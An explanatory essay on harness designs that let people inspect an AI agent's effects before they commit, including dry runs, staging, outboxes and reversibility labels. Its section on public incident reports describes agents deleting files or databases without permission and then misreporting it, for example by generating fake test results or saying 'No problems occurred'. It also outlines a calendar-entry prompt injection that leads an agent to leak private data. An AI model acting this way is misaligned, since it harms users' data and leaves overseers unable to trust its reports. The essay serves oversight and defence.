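# Making an AI agent's effects inspectable before they become irreversible

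## Why long delegated tasks need checking before their effects are final

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. People give agents tasks that change files, databases, payments and other people's inboxes, and some of those changes are hard or impossible to undo. People who delegate such tasks would like to see what the agent is going to change while they can still stop it. Programmers have several ways to make this possible, most of them older than AI agents, because the designers of databases and operating systems faced much the same problem with ordinary programs.

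The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request to do or look at one thing, such as running a command, editing a record or sending an email. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session can run to hundreds of these rounds. An effect is a change that a tool call makes to anything outside the model. Changing a customer's address is an effect, but looking it up ordinarily has none. Because every tool call goes through the harness, the harness can block, delay or record any of them.

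A hypothetical company with a database of 40,000 customers tells an agent to merge about 1,200 duplicate accounts, refund 300 double charges of $60 each, email those 300 customers, and leave alone any account under legal hold. A legal hold means that a lawsuit or investigation obliges the company to preserve the records as they are. If each merge, refund and email takes one tool call, the agent makes about 1,800 changes and pays out $18,000. It also makes many more calls to look things up.

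An effect commits when it becomes durable or visible to others and can no longer be undone automatically. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for holding back agents' actions, uses a similar definition. A merge that the agent makes on a scratch copy of the database has not committed, but an email commits when it leaves the company's server. A commit is a point of no return only if nobody can undo its effect or adequately make up for it. Effects can therefore be reversible, compensable or irreversible. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the company can ask for the $60 back or write it off. If it emails one customer the details of another's payments, the company cannot get that information back. The point of no return is often where an effect leaves the organisation. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Devvret Rishi of the data-security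 company Rubrik warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

Here, checking compliance means comparing what the agent did, and what it was about to do, with the instruction and its limits. Chen and colleagues write the constraints on what may commit at time *t* as C*ₜ* = (I*ₜ*, A*ₜ*, P*ₜ*), where I*ₜ* is the user's current intent, A*ₜ* is the authority the agent holds, and P*ₜ* is the policy in force. A violation is any effect that commits at time *t* without satisfying C*ₜ*. In the example, the intent covers the merges, refunds and emails, the agent's authority might stop at $60 per refund, and the legal hold is a matter of policy. The constraints that apply are those in force when an effect commits. If a lawyer places an account under hold at noon, the hold binds a merge that commits at one o'clock, even if the agent listed the duplicates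 that morning and every entry was then correct.

This comparison concerns only effects, not the model's motives, so an agent that merges a held account by mistake fails the check in the same way as one that does so deliberately.

### Why checking afterwards stops working

Suppose the task is only to correct the spelling of one customer's name. Checking afterwards is adequate because there is only one effect, and the person who asked for the correction opens the record within minutes and can easily fix the name if it is still wrong.

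None of that holds for the 1,800 changes. A reviewer who spends half a minute on each needs 15 hours. If the agent gets 99% of the 1,200 merges right, about 12 are wrong, and those 12 may not look unusual. By the time the reviewer reaches the first wrong merge, the agent may have sent all 300 emails.

The errors may also depend on one another. For example, early in the task the agent might merge the accounts of two people who share a name and have each paid the company $60. The merged account now shows two $60 payments, which look like a double charge, so the agent refunds one and sends an email about it. Given that record, the refund is reasonable and the email is accurate. The agent made its mistake several hundred calls earlier, when it merged the accounts. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that whether an effect should commit can depend on evidence spread over many earlier steps,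 and that a mechanism with access to only part of the history cannot distinguish a bad sequence from a good one when the visible parts are identical. Splitting the accounts later repairs the database but does not undo the refund or the email.

Agents can also now attempt much longer tasks than they could until recently. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task an agent completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check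 of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's method, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

These numbers describe how hard a task is rather than how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. So an agent might do more than three days of a person's work in an afternoon, which leaves little time for anyone to watch. METR also does not count a long run of small jobs as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task. By that standard much of the customer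 clean-up is short, since a person could settle any one merge in a few minutes. But checking depends on the number of effects as well as the difficulty of each, and the clean-up has a great many effects.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon also fails about half of the tasks of that length. METR can detect the failures because it chooses tasks that a program can score. A company has no such program for work on its customer database, and METR found that agents' measured performance drops substantially when scoring is holistic rather than automatic.

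### Evidence from public reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first systematic study of agents misusing their access to files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, which are public posts in which users report software faults. The others came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a register of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The remaining reports covered 13 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

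They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated method of attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. To define the finer labels, the researchers worked through 100 reports by hand. An agent labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. Their figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that lacked the relevant information.

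Where a report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, for instance by generating fake test results, in 11%. One agent stated "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. An agent's closing summary is therefore poor evidence of what it did. The summary can also overstate the damage. IT Brew recounts a case from July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, without permission, and then told him it could not be restored. In fact, saved checkpoints reversed the deletion.

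Users noticed more than the agents did. Among the reports with known user awareness, the user saw the harm immediately in 83%, realised only later in 10%, and never found out in 8% (figures are rounded). Of the harms with known recoverability, 40% were unrecoverable: 23% involved total loss, such as personal data with no backup, and 17% involved partial loss, such as work not yet saved to version control. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and only 31% were easy to fix. The awareness and recovery figures do not cover exactly the same reports, so they cannot be combined. Still, they suggest that slow detection was not the main problem, since many of these users' files were already gone and checking sooner afterwards would not have helped.

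The study is better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often. Public reports are not a random sample, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions lie behind them, so they give no rate of failure. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they got back in ten seconds, which probably inflates the unrecoverable share. The awareness figures understate unnoticed losses, because users don't report losses they never notice. The 8% are known only because security researchers described the attacks. The study also deals with files on users' own machines, mostly in programming work, so it provides little direct evidence about refunds or emails.

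In 130 of the 290 reports, the model took an action that did not match the user's intent. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 of those the instruction was no longer in the model's context. Long sessions carry this risk because harnesses compact the record of the session, which can remove the user's instructions. A user typically gives an instruction such as "Leave accounts under legal hold alone" once, at the start, and if compaction removes it, even a more capable model cannot follow it.

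Failures of the harness contributed to 218 reports, more than failures of the model did. Often the harness checked the text of a command when the danger lay in its effect. For example, a rule that blocks the usual delete command does not block the many other commands that also delete. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs an ordinary command to build a program that has a malicious outside component. The component's script reads the user's login key and changes the user's command-line settings. If the harness asks a person for approval, that person sees a harmless-looking build command, and afterwards neither the person nor the agent knows what happened. The researchers describe an information gap, because users and agents cannot reliably tell what a command will do to the files, and a control gap, because existing safeguards neither reliably prevent the harm nor support recovery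 from it.

### Separating the work from its commit

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) proposed that capable AI should aim to do what its principal means and check before acting, as a good employee would with a boss. In a later post, *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target*, Herd was more confident that developers would try this but less confident that it would be easy. The proposal works only if the principal has something informative to check in time. A plan in words may not be enough, because the build command above would look fine in any plan.

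An ordinary harness makes an agent's actions final as soon as it runs them. If the agent requests a merge, the harness runs it against the live database, and the merge commits before anyone can look at it. The methods for checking in time all separate doing the work from making it final, so that the agent can do some or all of the work and somebody can inspect the result first. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that works this way. Reviewers can look at actual changes instead of guessing at them from a command, as they must when approving each request in advance. They can also still reject the changes, which is too late to do in an audit afterwards.

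There are five such devices, and a single task may use several of them:

- A dry run reports what an action would change without changing it, so that the company could read a list of the proposed merges before the agent makes any.
- Staging lets the agent work on an isolated copy of the database, whose changes reach the real one only on commit.
- Undo keeps a change from being final for some time after it has happened, by restoring an earlier saved state or, where that is impossible, by making the harm good with a new action.
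- A staged commit holds outgoing effects, such as the 300 emails, in a store called an outbox until the task as a whole has passed a check.
- Human sign-off stops the work until a person has approved specified effects, and it is worth most just before a point of no return, since reviewers who face too many requests tend to stop reading them.

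## Which actions can be undone

Whether an action needs a preview, an outbox or a person's approval depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort agents' actions into four classes on this basis in *Revisable by Design*. They had in mind users who change their instructions halfway through a task, but the classes work equally well for mistakes, since in both cases the agent has done something that conflicts with what the user now wants.

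Zhai and colleagues separate the agent's own context, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the world state W, which is everything outside the agent that its actions can change. An action's class depends only on what it does to W. They write exec(a) for carrying out an action a, and ∘ for carrying out one action after another:

- An idempotent action does not change W. The formal condition is exec(a) ∘ exec(a) = exec(a), and the examples include reading a file and querying a database.
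- A reversible action has an inverse a⁻¹ such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id, where id means that everything is as it was before. Deleting a newly created file is the inverse of creating it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some further action comp(a) leaves W in a state that is acceptable under the user's current instructions. Cancelling a ticket for a fee compensates for booking it.
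- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. The examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The formula for the idempotent class does not match its description. An action is usually called idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, which is true of many actions that change things. Setting a flag on a customer's account is idempotent, but it changes the account, and Zhai and colleagues list setting a flag as reversible. Deleting a file is also idempotent, and it may be irreversible. Zhai and colleagues evidently mean "read-only", which is the clearer name.

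### What a conflict costs

Suppose a lawyer places an account under legal hold an hour after the agent has worked on it. According to Zhai and colleagues' main proposition, the burden of complying with a new constraint like this depends on the class of each conflicting action. If the agent only read the account, there is nothing to undo. If it took a conflicting action that is reversible, the burden is running the inverse, which is usually small. If the action is compensable, it creates a burden that no algorithm can avoid once the agent has acted. If the action is irreversible, full compliance is impossible.

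Each case of the proof follows in one line from the definitions, so the proposition is only as useful as the classification behind it. The proposition also slightly overstates the last case, because the irreversible class includes actions that could be compensated for, but only with prohibitive effort. Full compliance is possible for those actions, even though nobody will do the work. A more capable model may make fewer conflicting changes, but it cannot make an existing one easier to repair. To make repair easier, developers have to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancel function, or move the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

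Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio ρ(T) for a task T as the fraction of available tools that are read-only or reversible. Suppose the agent doing the customer clean-up has five tools, which search for customers, read a record, merge accounts, issue refunds and send emails. If merges are reversible but refunds and emails are not, ρ = 3/5 = 0.6. A corollary gives a lower bound of (1 − ρ) × n on the expected number of actions with unavoidable costs in a run of n actions.

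The corollary does not hold in general, because the ratio counts tools while n counts calls. If the agent makes 4,000 lookups on top of its 1,800 changes, the corollary predicts at least 0.4 × 5,800 = 2,320 costly actions, but only the 600 refunds and emails are costly. The bound is guaranteed only if the agent uses the costly tools at least in proportion to their number. It fails in Zhai and colleagues' own case study, where the ratio of 0.25 implies at least 6.75 costly actions among the first nine, but eight were read-only or reversible and one was compensable. Even a compensable action needs correcting only if it conflicts with the instructions, and most of the 300 refunds presumably won't.

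Their experiments give the ratio mixed support. On simulated tasks, they compared an agent that received a revised instruction partway through, and rolled back to just before the earliest conflict, with one that had the revised instruction from the start. They scored quality from 1 to 5. The agent with advance knowledge scored 0.19 points higher when every tool was read-only or reversible (a ratio of 1), 0.77 higher at a ratio of 0.75, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. (Their text gives the last gap as 0.87, but the scores in their table differ by 0.44.) Revisions were harder to absorb when some tools were neither read-only nor reversible, but the difficulty did not rise steadily with the share of such tools. For a company planning a task, the expected number of refunds and emails is a better guide than the ratio.

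### Whether an effect can wait

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies effects by whether they can be delayed as well as whether they can be undone. The Atomix program sits between an agent and its tools. It carries out reversible effects at once, including those that are reversible at a cost, and compensates for them if the task fails. It stores effects such as local file writes until the transaction commits. It holds back calls for emails, transfers and physical actions, tells the agent that the action is queued, and lets each call through only when the transaction passes its commit rule.

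Nobody can unsend an email, but it matters more that sending can be delayed. The agent needs nothing back from these 300 emails, and no later step depends on them, so the harness can hold them all until somebody has checked the merges and refunds. Deleting a held email undoes it completely. A company that considers only whether an action can be undone might instead ask a person to approve each email before the agent moves on.

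Other effects cannot be delayed, though they can be reversed or compensated for. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately so that the agent receives real confirmations, and cancels them if the flight booking fails. The hotel sees a booking in the meantime and may charge a cancellation fee. The hardest effects are those that can be neither delayed nor reversed, such as buying a non-refundable ticket whose reference number the agent needs for the rest of the task. Any check must come before the purchase, when the agent has done only part of the task.

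### Scoring a sequence of actions

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn reversibility into a number. A person they call the curator records in advance how each tool's effects can be undone, if at all, and gives each record a weight w between 0 and 1 for confidence in it. The records fall into five tiers:

| Tier | What the curator records | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes the effect | w |
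| T2 | The effect is undoable while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool partly makes up for the effect, at a named loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The effect reaches an outside person or system | 0 |

A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, and in the main experiments POLAR blocked any sequence that scored below 0.80. Suppose the curator of the customer database puts a merge in T1 with w = 1, and a refund in T3 with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10. The merge scores 1 and the refund scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so the sequence scores 0.855 and passes. If the agent adds an email, which belongs in T5 and scores 0, the sequence also scores 0 and POLAR blocks it.

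This rule is sensible for the email, since no number of reversible merges makes up for one irreversible disclosure, but it does not account for the number of actions. If 1,200 merges each score 0.99, the whole run scores 0.99, the same as a single merge. If 0.99 were the independent chance that each undo would work, about 12 of the 1,200 would fail, and the chance that all would succeed would be roughly six in a million. POLAR adds up the losses over a sequence, but it uses the total only to choose between recovery paths, not to decide whether to block. Kang and colleagues describe the recovery path as a hypothesis because POLAR does not test the undo by running it.

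The score doesn't measure whether the user wants the action. In a simulated shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they have outside effects, even though they can be legitimate requests. Conversely, *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a standard set of reversibility labels for agents' tools, warns that a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

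### The customer clean-up, action by action

Exact inverses are rarer than they look. Kang and colleagues found none between different tools in their airline system, where rebooking a cancelled reservation produces a new reservation number. A company can split a merged account, but if that gives one customer a new account number, old invoices may point to the wrong place, and the split only compensates for the merge. To reverse the merge exactly, the company has to save both original records and everything that refers to them.

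The sources disagree about how to classify sent emails. Zhai and colleagues call them compensable because the agent can send a correction. Mohammadi and colleagues treat them as irreversible, and Kang and colleagues put outgoing messages in T5. The right classification depends on what the email says. A correction is adequate if the email gave the wrong refund date, but not if it disclosed another customer's payments.

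| Action | If it turns out to be wrong | Class | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | Nothing to undo | Read-only | No need |
| Merge two accounts after saving full copies | Restore the originals | Reversible | Yes, if the agent has a working copy |
| Merge two accounts without saving copies | Staff rebuild them from other records | Compensable at best | Yes, if the agent has a working copy |
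| Merge an account under legal hold | Restoring the record does not erase the breach | Best treated as irreversible | The agent should not do it at all |
| Refund $60 | Ask for the money back or write it off | Compensable | Yes |
| Email a customer the wrong refund date | Send a correction | Compensable | Yes |
| Email a customer someone else's payment details | Nothing retrieves the information | Irreversible | Yes |

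The harness can detect which tool the agent is calling more easily than which emails contain a mistake, so it is safer to label the email tool by the worst effect it can have. This does the company little harm here, because all the emails can wait.

### Cases where the class changes

A deletion can be undone only if there is a complete backup, even though the command is the same either way. *Can You Undo It?* points out that, along with the backup, whoever runs the system has to supply a command that restores it and a way to protect changes that others have made since. If a customer updates their address after the backup is made and the company then restores the old record, the new address is lost.

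Time alone can change the class of a booking. A hotel room with free cancellation until Friday is reversible or cheaply compensable on Thursday and may be irreversible on Saturday. POLAR's T2 tier can express this deadline as a condition, but POLAR checks it when the agent proposes the booking, and the company may discover a mistake only after the deadline. A more careful label would depend on whether someone will check the work before the deadline.

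Reading can have effects that cannot be undone. If an agent opens a file of passwords by mistake, the harness can remove the passwords from the agent's context, but not from a message the agent has already sent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), on the supervision of agents, likewise notes that cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. It recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as its command. Fetching a web page is a borderline case. Zhai and colleagues count it as read-only, whereas *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for agents that extend their own tools, counts it as impossible to undo. Fetching does not change the page, but the request leaves the organisation and can carry information with it.

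The danger of letting an agent read data depends on its other tools. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions in a calendar entry, for example, then look up private data and send it out.

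Undoing an action can also have side effects. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the harm that agents do when attackers mislead them, labels creating a calendar event as reversible but cancelling one as irreversible. The obvious way to undo creating a meeting is to cancel it, which often sends a notice to everyone invited. In the clean-up, a customer may learn of a refund only from the notice that it was reversed, so the company might prefer to write off the $60.

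Finally, a long series of reversible steps may not be reversible as a whole. The steps must be undone in reverse order, and each reversal works only if the state is what the original action left behind. Suppose the agent merges account A into B and then B into C. B must be split from C before A can be split from B, and by then a customer may have changed the combined record. Reversal can also take too long. If an employee needs two minutes to reverse each merge, reversing all 1,200 takes 40 hours, and the company may decide to leave the errors in place. By Zhai and colleagues' definition, a prohibitive cost is enough to make something irreversible.

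### Who supplies the labels

A harness can treat sending an email differently from a lookup only if it has some way to distinguish them. Often the tool's author provides it. In the Model Context Protocol, authors can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside entities. Any hint the author leaves out defaults to the riskier answer.

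None of these hints records whether a change can be undone. The protocol contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and the maintainers advise authors to mark additive operations as non-destructive. Sending an email destroys nothing, so an author who follows this advice could reasonably mark an email tool as non-destructive, even though nobody can recall the message. A harness that asks for approval only before destructive actions would then let the agent send emails without approval. The outside-world hint would help, but it also applies to a harmless web search.

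Tool authors can also be careless or dishonest. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. The protocol's reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, says software should never decide how to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted source. Many authors supply no hints, and harnesses vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

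POLAR relies on a curator instead of the author. A language model can draft the records, but they do not count until the curator approves them. This makes the assumptions easy to inspect, though not necessarily correct, and Kang and colleagues did not measure how much work curation takes or how often curators make mistakes. The harness in *L3M* instead works out each tool's label from the kinds of effect the tool can have. A tool can be declared less undoable than the harness calculated, but the harness refuses to start if a tool is declared more undoable. That removes the incentive to exaggerate how undoable a tool is, but the harness still depends on its designers having classified the kinds of effect correctly.

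Mohammadi and colleagues tested the effect of mislabelling an irreversible action. They ran a workflow that sent real messages to a test address and made it fail in five ways, 100 times each, so that none of the 500 messages should have gone out. Atomix sent none of them when the action was labelled correctly, but 300 when it was mislabelled. In a separate control, Atomix delivered all 500 messages that it should have sent, so the correct label had not simply stopped all email.

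The 60% is an average over five kinds of failure, which the researchers chose to make equally common. Every message leaked when the agent dropped an alternative plan it had been pursuing, when the data it had read was out of date, and when the task timed out. None leaked when a tool failed or when a final check rejected the task. A company's own rate would therefore depend on its mix of failures. In another test by the same researchers, a wrong label leaked 17 irreversible effects in 200 trials, and leaving out the instructions for compensation leaked 35. Labels that covered too few records produced 66 inconsistencies in 200 trials. Labels that covered too many caused no leaks or inconsistencies, although they can slow the work by making agents wait for each other.

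A company could make the harmful mistake in good faith. Suppose its programmers follow Zhai and colleagues and label the email tool as compensable, because the agent can always send a correction. The label may be correct for most of the emails, but Atomix carries out compensable effects immediately, so all 300 would go out before anyone had checked the merges.

### How common irreversible actions are

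*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the best available figure on how often agents take irreversible actions in real use. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a session of 500 calls would contain four irreversible ones on average, few enough for a person to examine each properly.

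The average is a poor guide to any particular task. In the clean-up, the 300 emails were about 5% of the 5,800 calls, more than six times the average, and a sixth of the 1,800 changes. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled calls, and programmers work mostly on files that they can restore. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Some of the 8,000 calls may have been tests, because Anthropic could not tell whether an agent was acting on a live system.

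The 0.8% may also be too low. Claude classified each call separately, with the conversation that led up to it as context, and Anthropic could not reconstruct how the calls combined into longer sequences. A deletion may look harmless if nothing in the conversation shows that the file has no backup, and a count of single calls leaves out cases such as a thousand merges that are each reversible but impractical to reverse together. The figure is compatible with the large share of unrecoverable harms in Zhong and colleagues' reports. Those reports cover only things that went wrong, and irreversible actions can be a tiny share of what agents do while still accounting for much of the lasting damage.

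## Dry runs: previewing an action without carrying it out

In the customer clean-up, a dry run lets a reviewer remove a wrong merge from a list in seconds, whereas an employee might need minutes to reverse it afterwards. Some tools can preview their own actions. For others, the harness can check the text of a command before running it, or have a model predict the result.

### Previews built into a tool

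Terraform, a HashiCorp program, sets up servers and other computing infrastructure to match a written description. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan command reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the description, and lists the changes that would make the two match. The user can save this list to a file and later pass it to the apply command, which carries out the changes. Without a saved file, the apply command makes a new plan and asks the user to approve it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing a saved file as approval of everything in it, including deletions, and does not ask again. An agent that can run both commands could therefore save a plan and apply it without any review, so the harness has to withhold the apply command until somebody has read the file.

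Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, can preview a change through a server-side dry run. Normally its server checks a request, passes it through plug-ins called admission controllers, which may alter or reject it, and stores the resulting object. In a server-side dry run, the server performs every stage except storage and returns the object it would have stored. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for this feature, distinguishes it from a client-side dry run, in which the user's program prints the object without sending it to the server. Only the server-side version can show, for example, that the object already exists.

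An agent could easily misuse Kubernetes' dry-run feature. The request must contain the setting dryRun=All, and if the agent writes dryRun without a value, Kubernetes makes the real change. A dry run also requires the same permissions as the real change, so a company can't use permissions to let an agent preview deletions but not carry them out. It is safer for the harness to add dryRun=All itself.

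In a database such as PostgreSQL, a program can preview a change by making it and then cancelling it. The program opens a transaction, runs the merges, examines the results and issues a ROLLBACK, which cancels every update since the transaction began. PostgreSQL hides an open transaction's updates from other users. The preview includes the effects of triggers, functions that the database runs automatically when particular data changes. According to PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, a trigger runs in the same transaction as the statement that set it off, so the rollback cancels its updates too. One trigger can set off others, with no fixed limit on the length of the chain, and few people could predict all the effects from reading the original command.

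PostgreSQL also has an EXPLAIN command, which shows how the database would search for the records and estimates how many it would find, but does not list them. Adding the word ANALYZE makes the database run the statement, so an agent that ran EXPLAIN ANALYZE on a deletion as a precaution would delete the records. PostgreSQL's documentation page *EXPLAIN* therefore tells users to run such a command inside a transaction and then roll the transaction back.

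### Checking a command or edit before it runs

Many commands have no preview, but a program can still examine their text for mistakes. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested such checks on actions typical of coding agents. Althoubi distinguishes a clean failure, in which the action does not take effect and the agent finds out, from a silent failure, in which the action has the wrong effect and no error appears. An agent can recover from a clean failure by trying again, but it has no reason to retry after a silent one.

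Althoubi assembled 9,930 shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, for 482 tools. A fifth of them were valid, and each of the others contained one of four planted errors: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option, or an invalid short option. The checker tested the syntax with the shell's own parser, looked up whether the program was installed, and compared the options with those in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, usually in under three milliseconds. The syntax and program checks caught every syntax error and nonexistent program, which made up half of all the planted errors, and raised no false alarms. All the false alarms involved real options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text.

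A 10% false-alarm rate would be more of a nuisance in practice than in this test, where four fifths of the commands were invalid. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which 20 are invalid. At Althoubi's rates, the checker would catch 19 of them but also flag 98 valid ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only for a syntax error or a missing program, and giving a warning for a suspicious option. Skipping the check for one ambiguous type of option also cut the false-alarm rate to 7.0%. This didn't lower the detection rate, but it couldn't have, because none of the planted errors was of that type.

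Althoubi slightly altered 224 Python files, as might happen after an agent reads a file but before it edits it, and then tried 640 edits on them. When edits identified their target by line number, shifting the text by one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that identified their target by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unaltered files, because some files had several functions with the same name. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace never changed the wrong place, but they succeeded in only 17.6% of trials on altered files. Looser matching raised the success rate to 97.7% and failed silently 2.3% of the time, but on edits with several parts it failed silently 39% of the time. A stricter method, which refused whenever a match was weak or ambiguous, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of single edits to altered files.

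The same precaution makes sense for a customer database. An instruction to merge rows 412 and 413 will merge the wrong records if somebody has inserted a row above them. If the instruction gives both customer numbers and the names that should go with them, the harness can refuse the merge when either name doesn't match.

These checks establish only that an action can run as written. A command that deletes the wrong folder passes if its syntax is correct, and a merge of two unrelated customers' records passes if both customer numbers exist. The errors in the study were also artificial. Althoubi tested only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, all of them valid, so the results do not show how often real agents make the mistakes that the checks catch.

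### Predicting the result with a model

A harness can also have a model predict what a tool would return instead of calling the tool. An early example is ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), which Kang and colleagues describe as emulating tool calls in a sandbox before deployment. A language model simulates the tools, so developers can look for dangerous behaviour without building a working version of each tool.

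Simulation of this kind is more useful for testing an agent in general than for approving a particular action. A model can predict that a merge will combine two payment histories, but it cannot determine whether an account is under legal hold unless the harness gives it the account's record, in which case the harness could check for the hold directly. Errors also accumulate when each prediction builds on the one before. If each prediction has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 predictions in a sequence are right is about 37%.

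POLAR, Kang and colleagues' program for scoring reversibility, rebuilds the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls, then looks for a recorded way to undo the proposed action. It does not try to predict the action's full result. In simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three settings, using POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline setting, the scores of four weaker models rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Perhaps blocking actions helps an agent that is often wrong but hinders one that is more often right, though Kang and colleagues did not establish the cause. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they are weak evidence about whether POLAR makes agents safer.

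### What the preview of the clean-up shows

Suppose the harness runs the agent's proposed merges inside a transaction, lists them and rolls them back. The company expected about 1,200 merges, but the list has 1,460, including 14 that involve accounts under legal hold.

Those 14 plainly violate the instruction, and a program can find them by comparing the list with the company's register of holds. It would be better for the reviewer to find out how they got on the list than just to delete them, since an agent that has lost the instruction about legal holds may have lost others too.

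Removing the 14 leaves 1,446 merges, still 246 more than the company estimated. Either the agent's test for duplicates is too loose or the estimate was too low, and checking a small random sample would probably show which. If there are only 1,200 duplicates, at least 246 of the proposed merges, or 17%, are wrong, even if the agent has found every true duplicate. A random sample of 50 would then contain eight or nine wrong merges on average, and a reviewer who spent half a minute on each of the 50 would finish in 25 minutes.

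The reviewer would have learned less from a total close to 1,200. The agent could propose 1,200 merges, 100 of them wrong, and miss 100 real duplicates, which would not appear on the list. The comparison with the register also misses any hold that a lawyer mentioned in an email but never entered. And the reviewer can't see from a list of merges that the agent, after merging two strangers who each paid $60, would refund one of them.

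### Effects that the preview leaves out

The merges may also set off other programs. PostgreSQL can notify outside programs when data changes, and the company's mailing program might respond to each merge by emailing the customer. According to PostgreSQL's *NOTIFY* documentation, the database delivers these notifications only if the transaction commits. The rehearsal therefore sends no emails, but the reviewer also doesn't learn about the 1,460 emails that the real merges would cause. Once the merges commit, the server cannot take the notifications back.

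According to PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS*, the database also waits until the transaction commits to check "deferred" constraints, which are rules about what the data may contain. A merge that passes the rehearsal may therefore fail in the real run, unless the harness switches those constraints to immediate checking before it rolls back. The rollback cannot undo some effects. If a trigger contacts an outside service, the rehearsal contacts it too. Even inside the database, the rollback does not return numbers issued from a PostgreSQL sequence, so a rehearsal that creates new customer numbers leaves a gap in the numbering, which is usually harmless.

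Kubernetes rejects a dry run if the real request would trigger an admission controller that has side effects. Developers of outside controllers declare whether theirs are safe, so this protection depends on correct labels, as the hints in the Model Context Protocol do. Refusing is inconvenient, but a reviewer with no preview at least knows that something remains to be checked. An isolated copy of the company's systems could reveal more of these effects if it included the mailing program.

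### When the data changes after the preview

If a reviewer approves the list on Monday and the harness runs the merges on Tuesday, customers will probably have changed some of the records in between. HashiCorp warns Terraform users about the same problem, and Terraform's saved plans have a safeguard against it. In kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, the user apparentlymart explains that Terraform numbers each version of its record of the infrastructure and stores the current number in the plan. When someone applies the plan, Terraform refuses to proceed if that number differs from the latest one.

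A single version number would not suit the customer database, because any change to the database would make the plan stale, even one unrelated to it. With 40,000 customers, somebody would probably update an address before the reviewer had finished reading, and the agent would have to start again. Checking Terraform's version number can also miss changes that matter, because the number goes up only when Terraform's own record changes. It stays the same if someone alters the infrastructure by other means after the plan was made.

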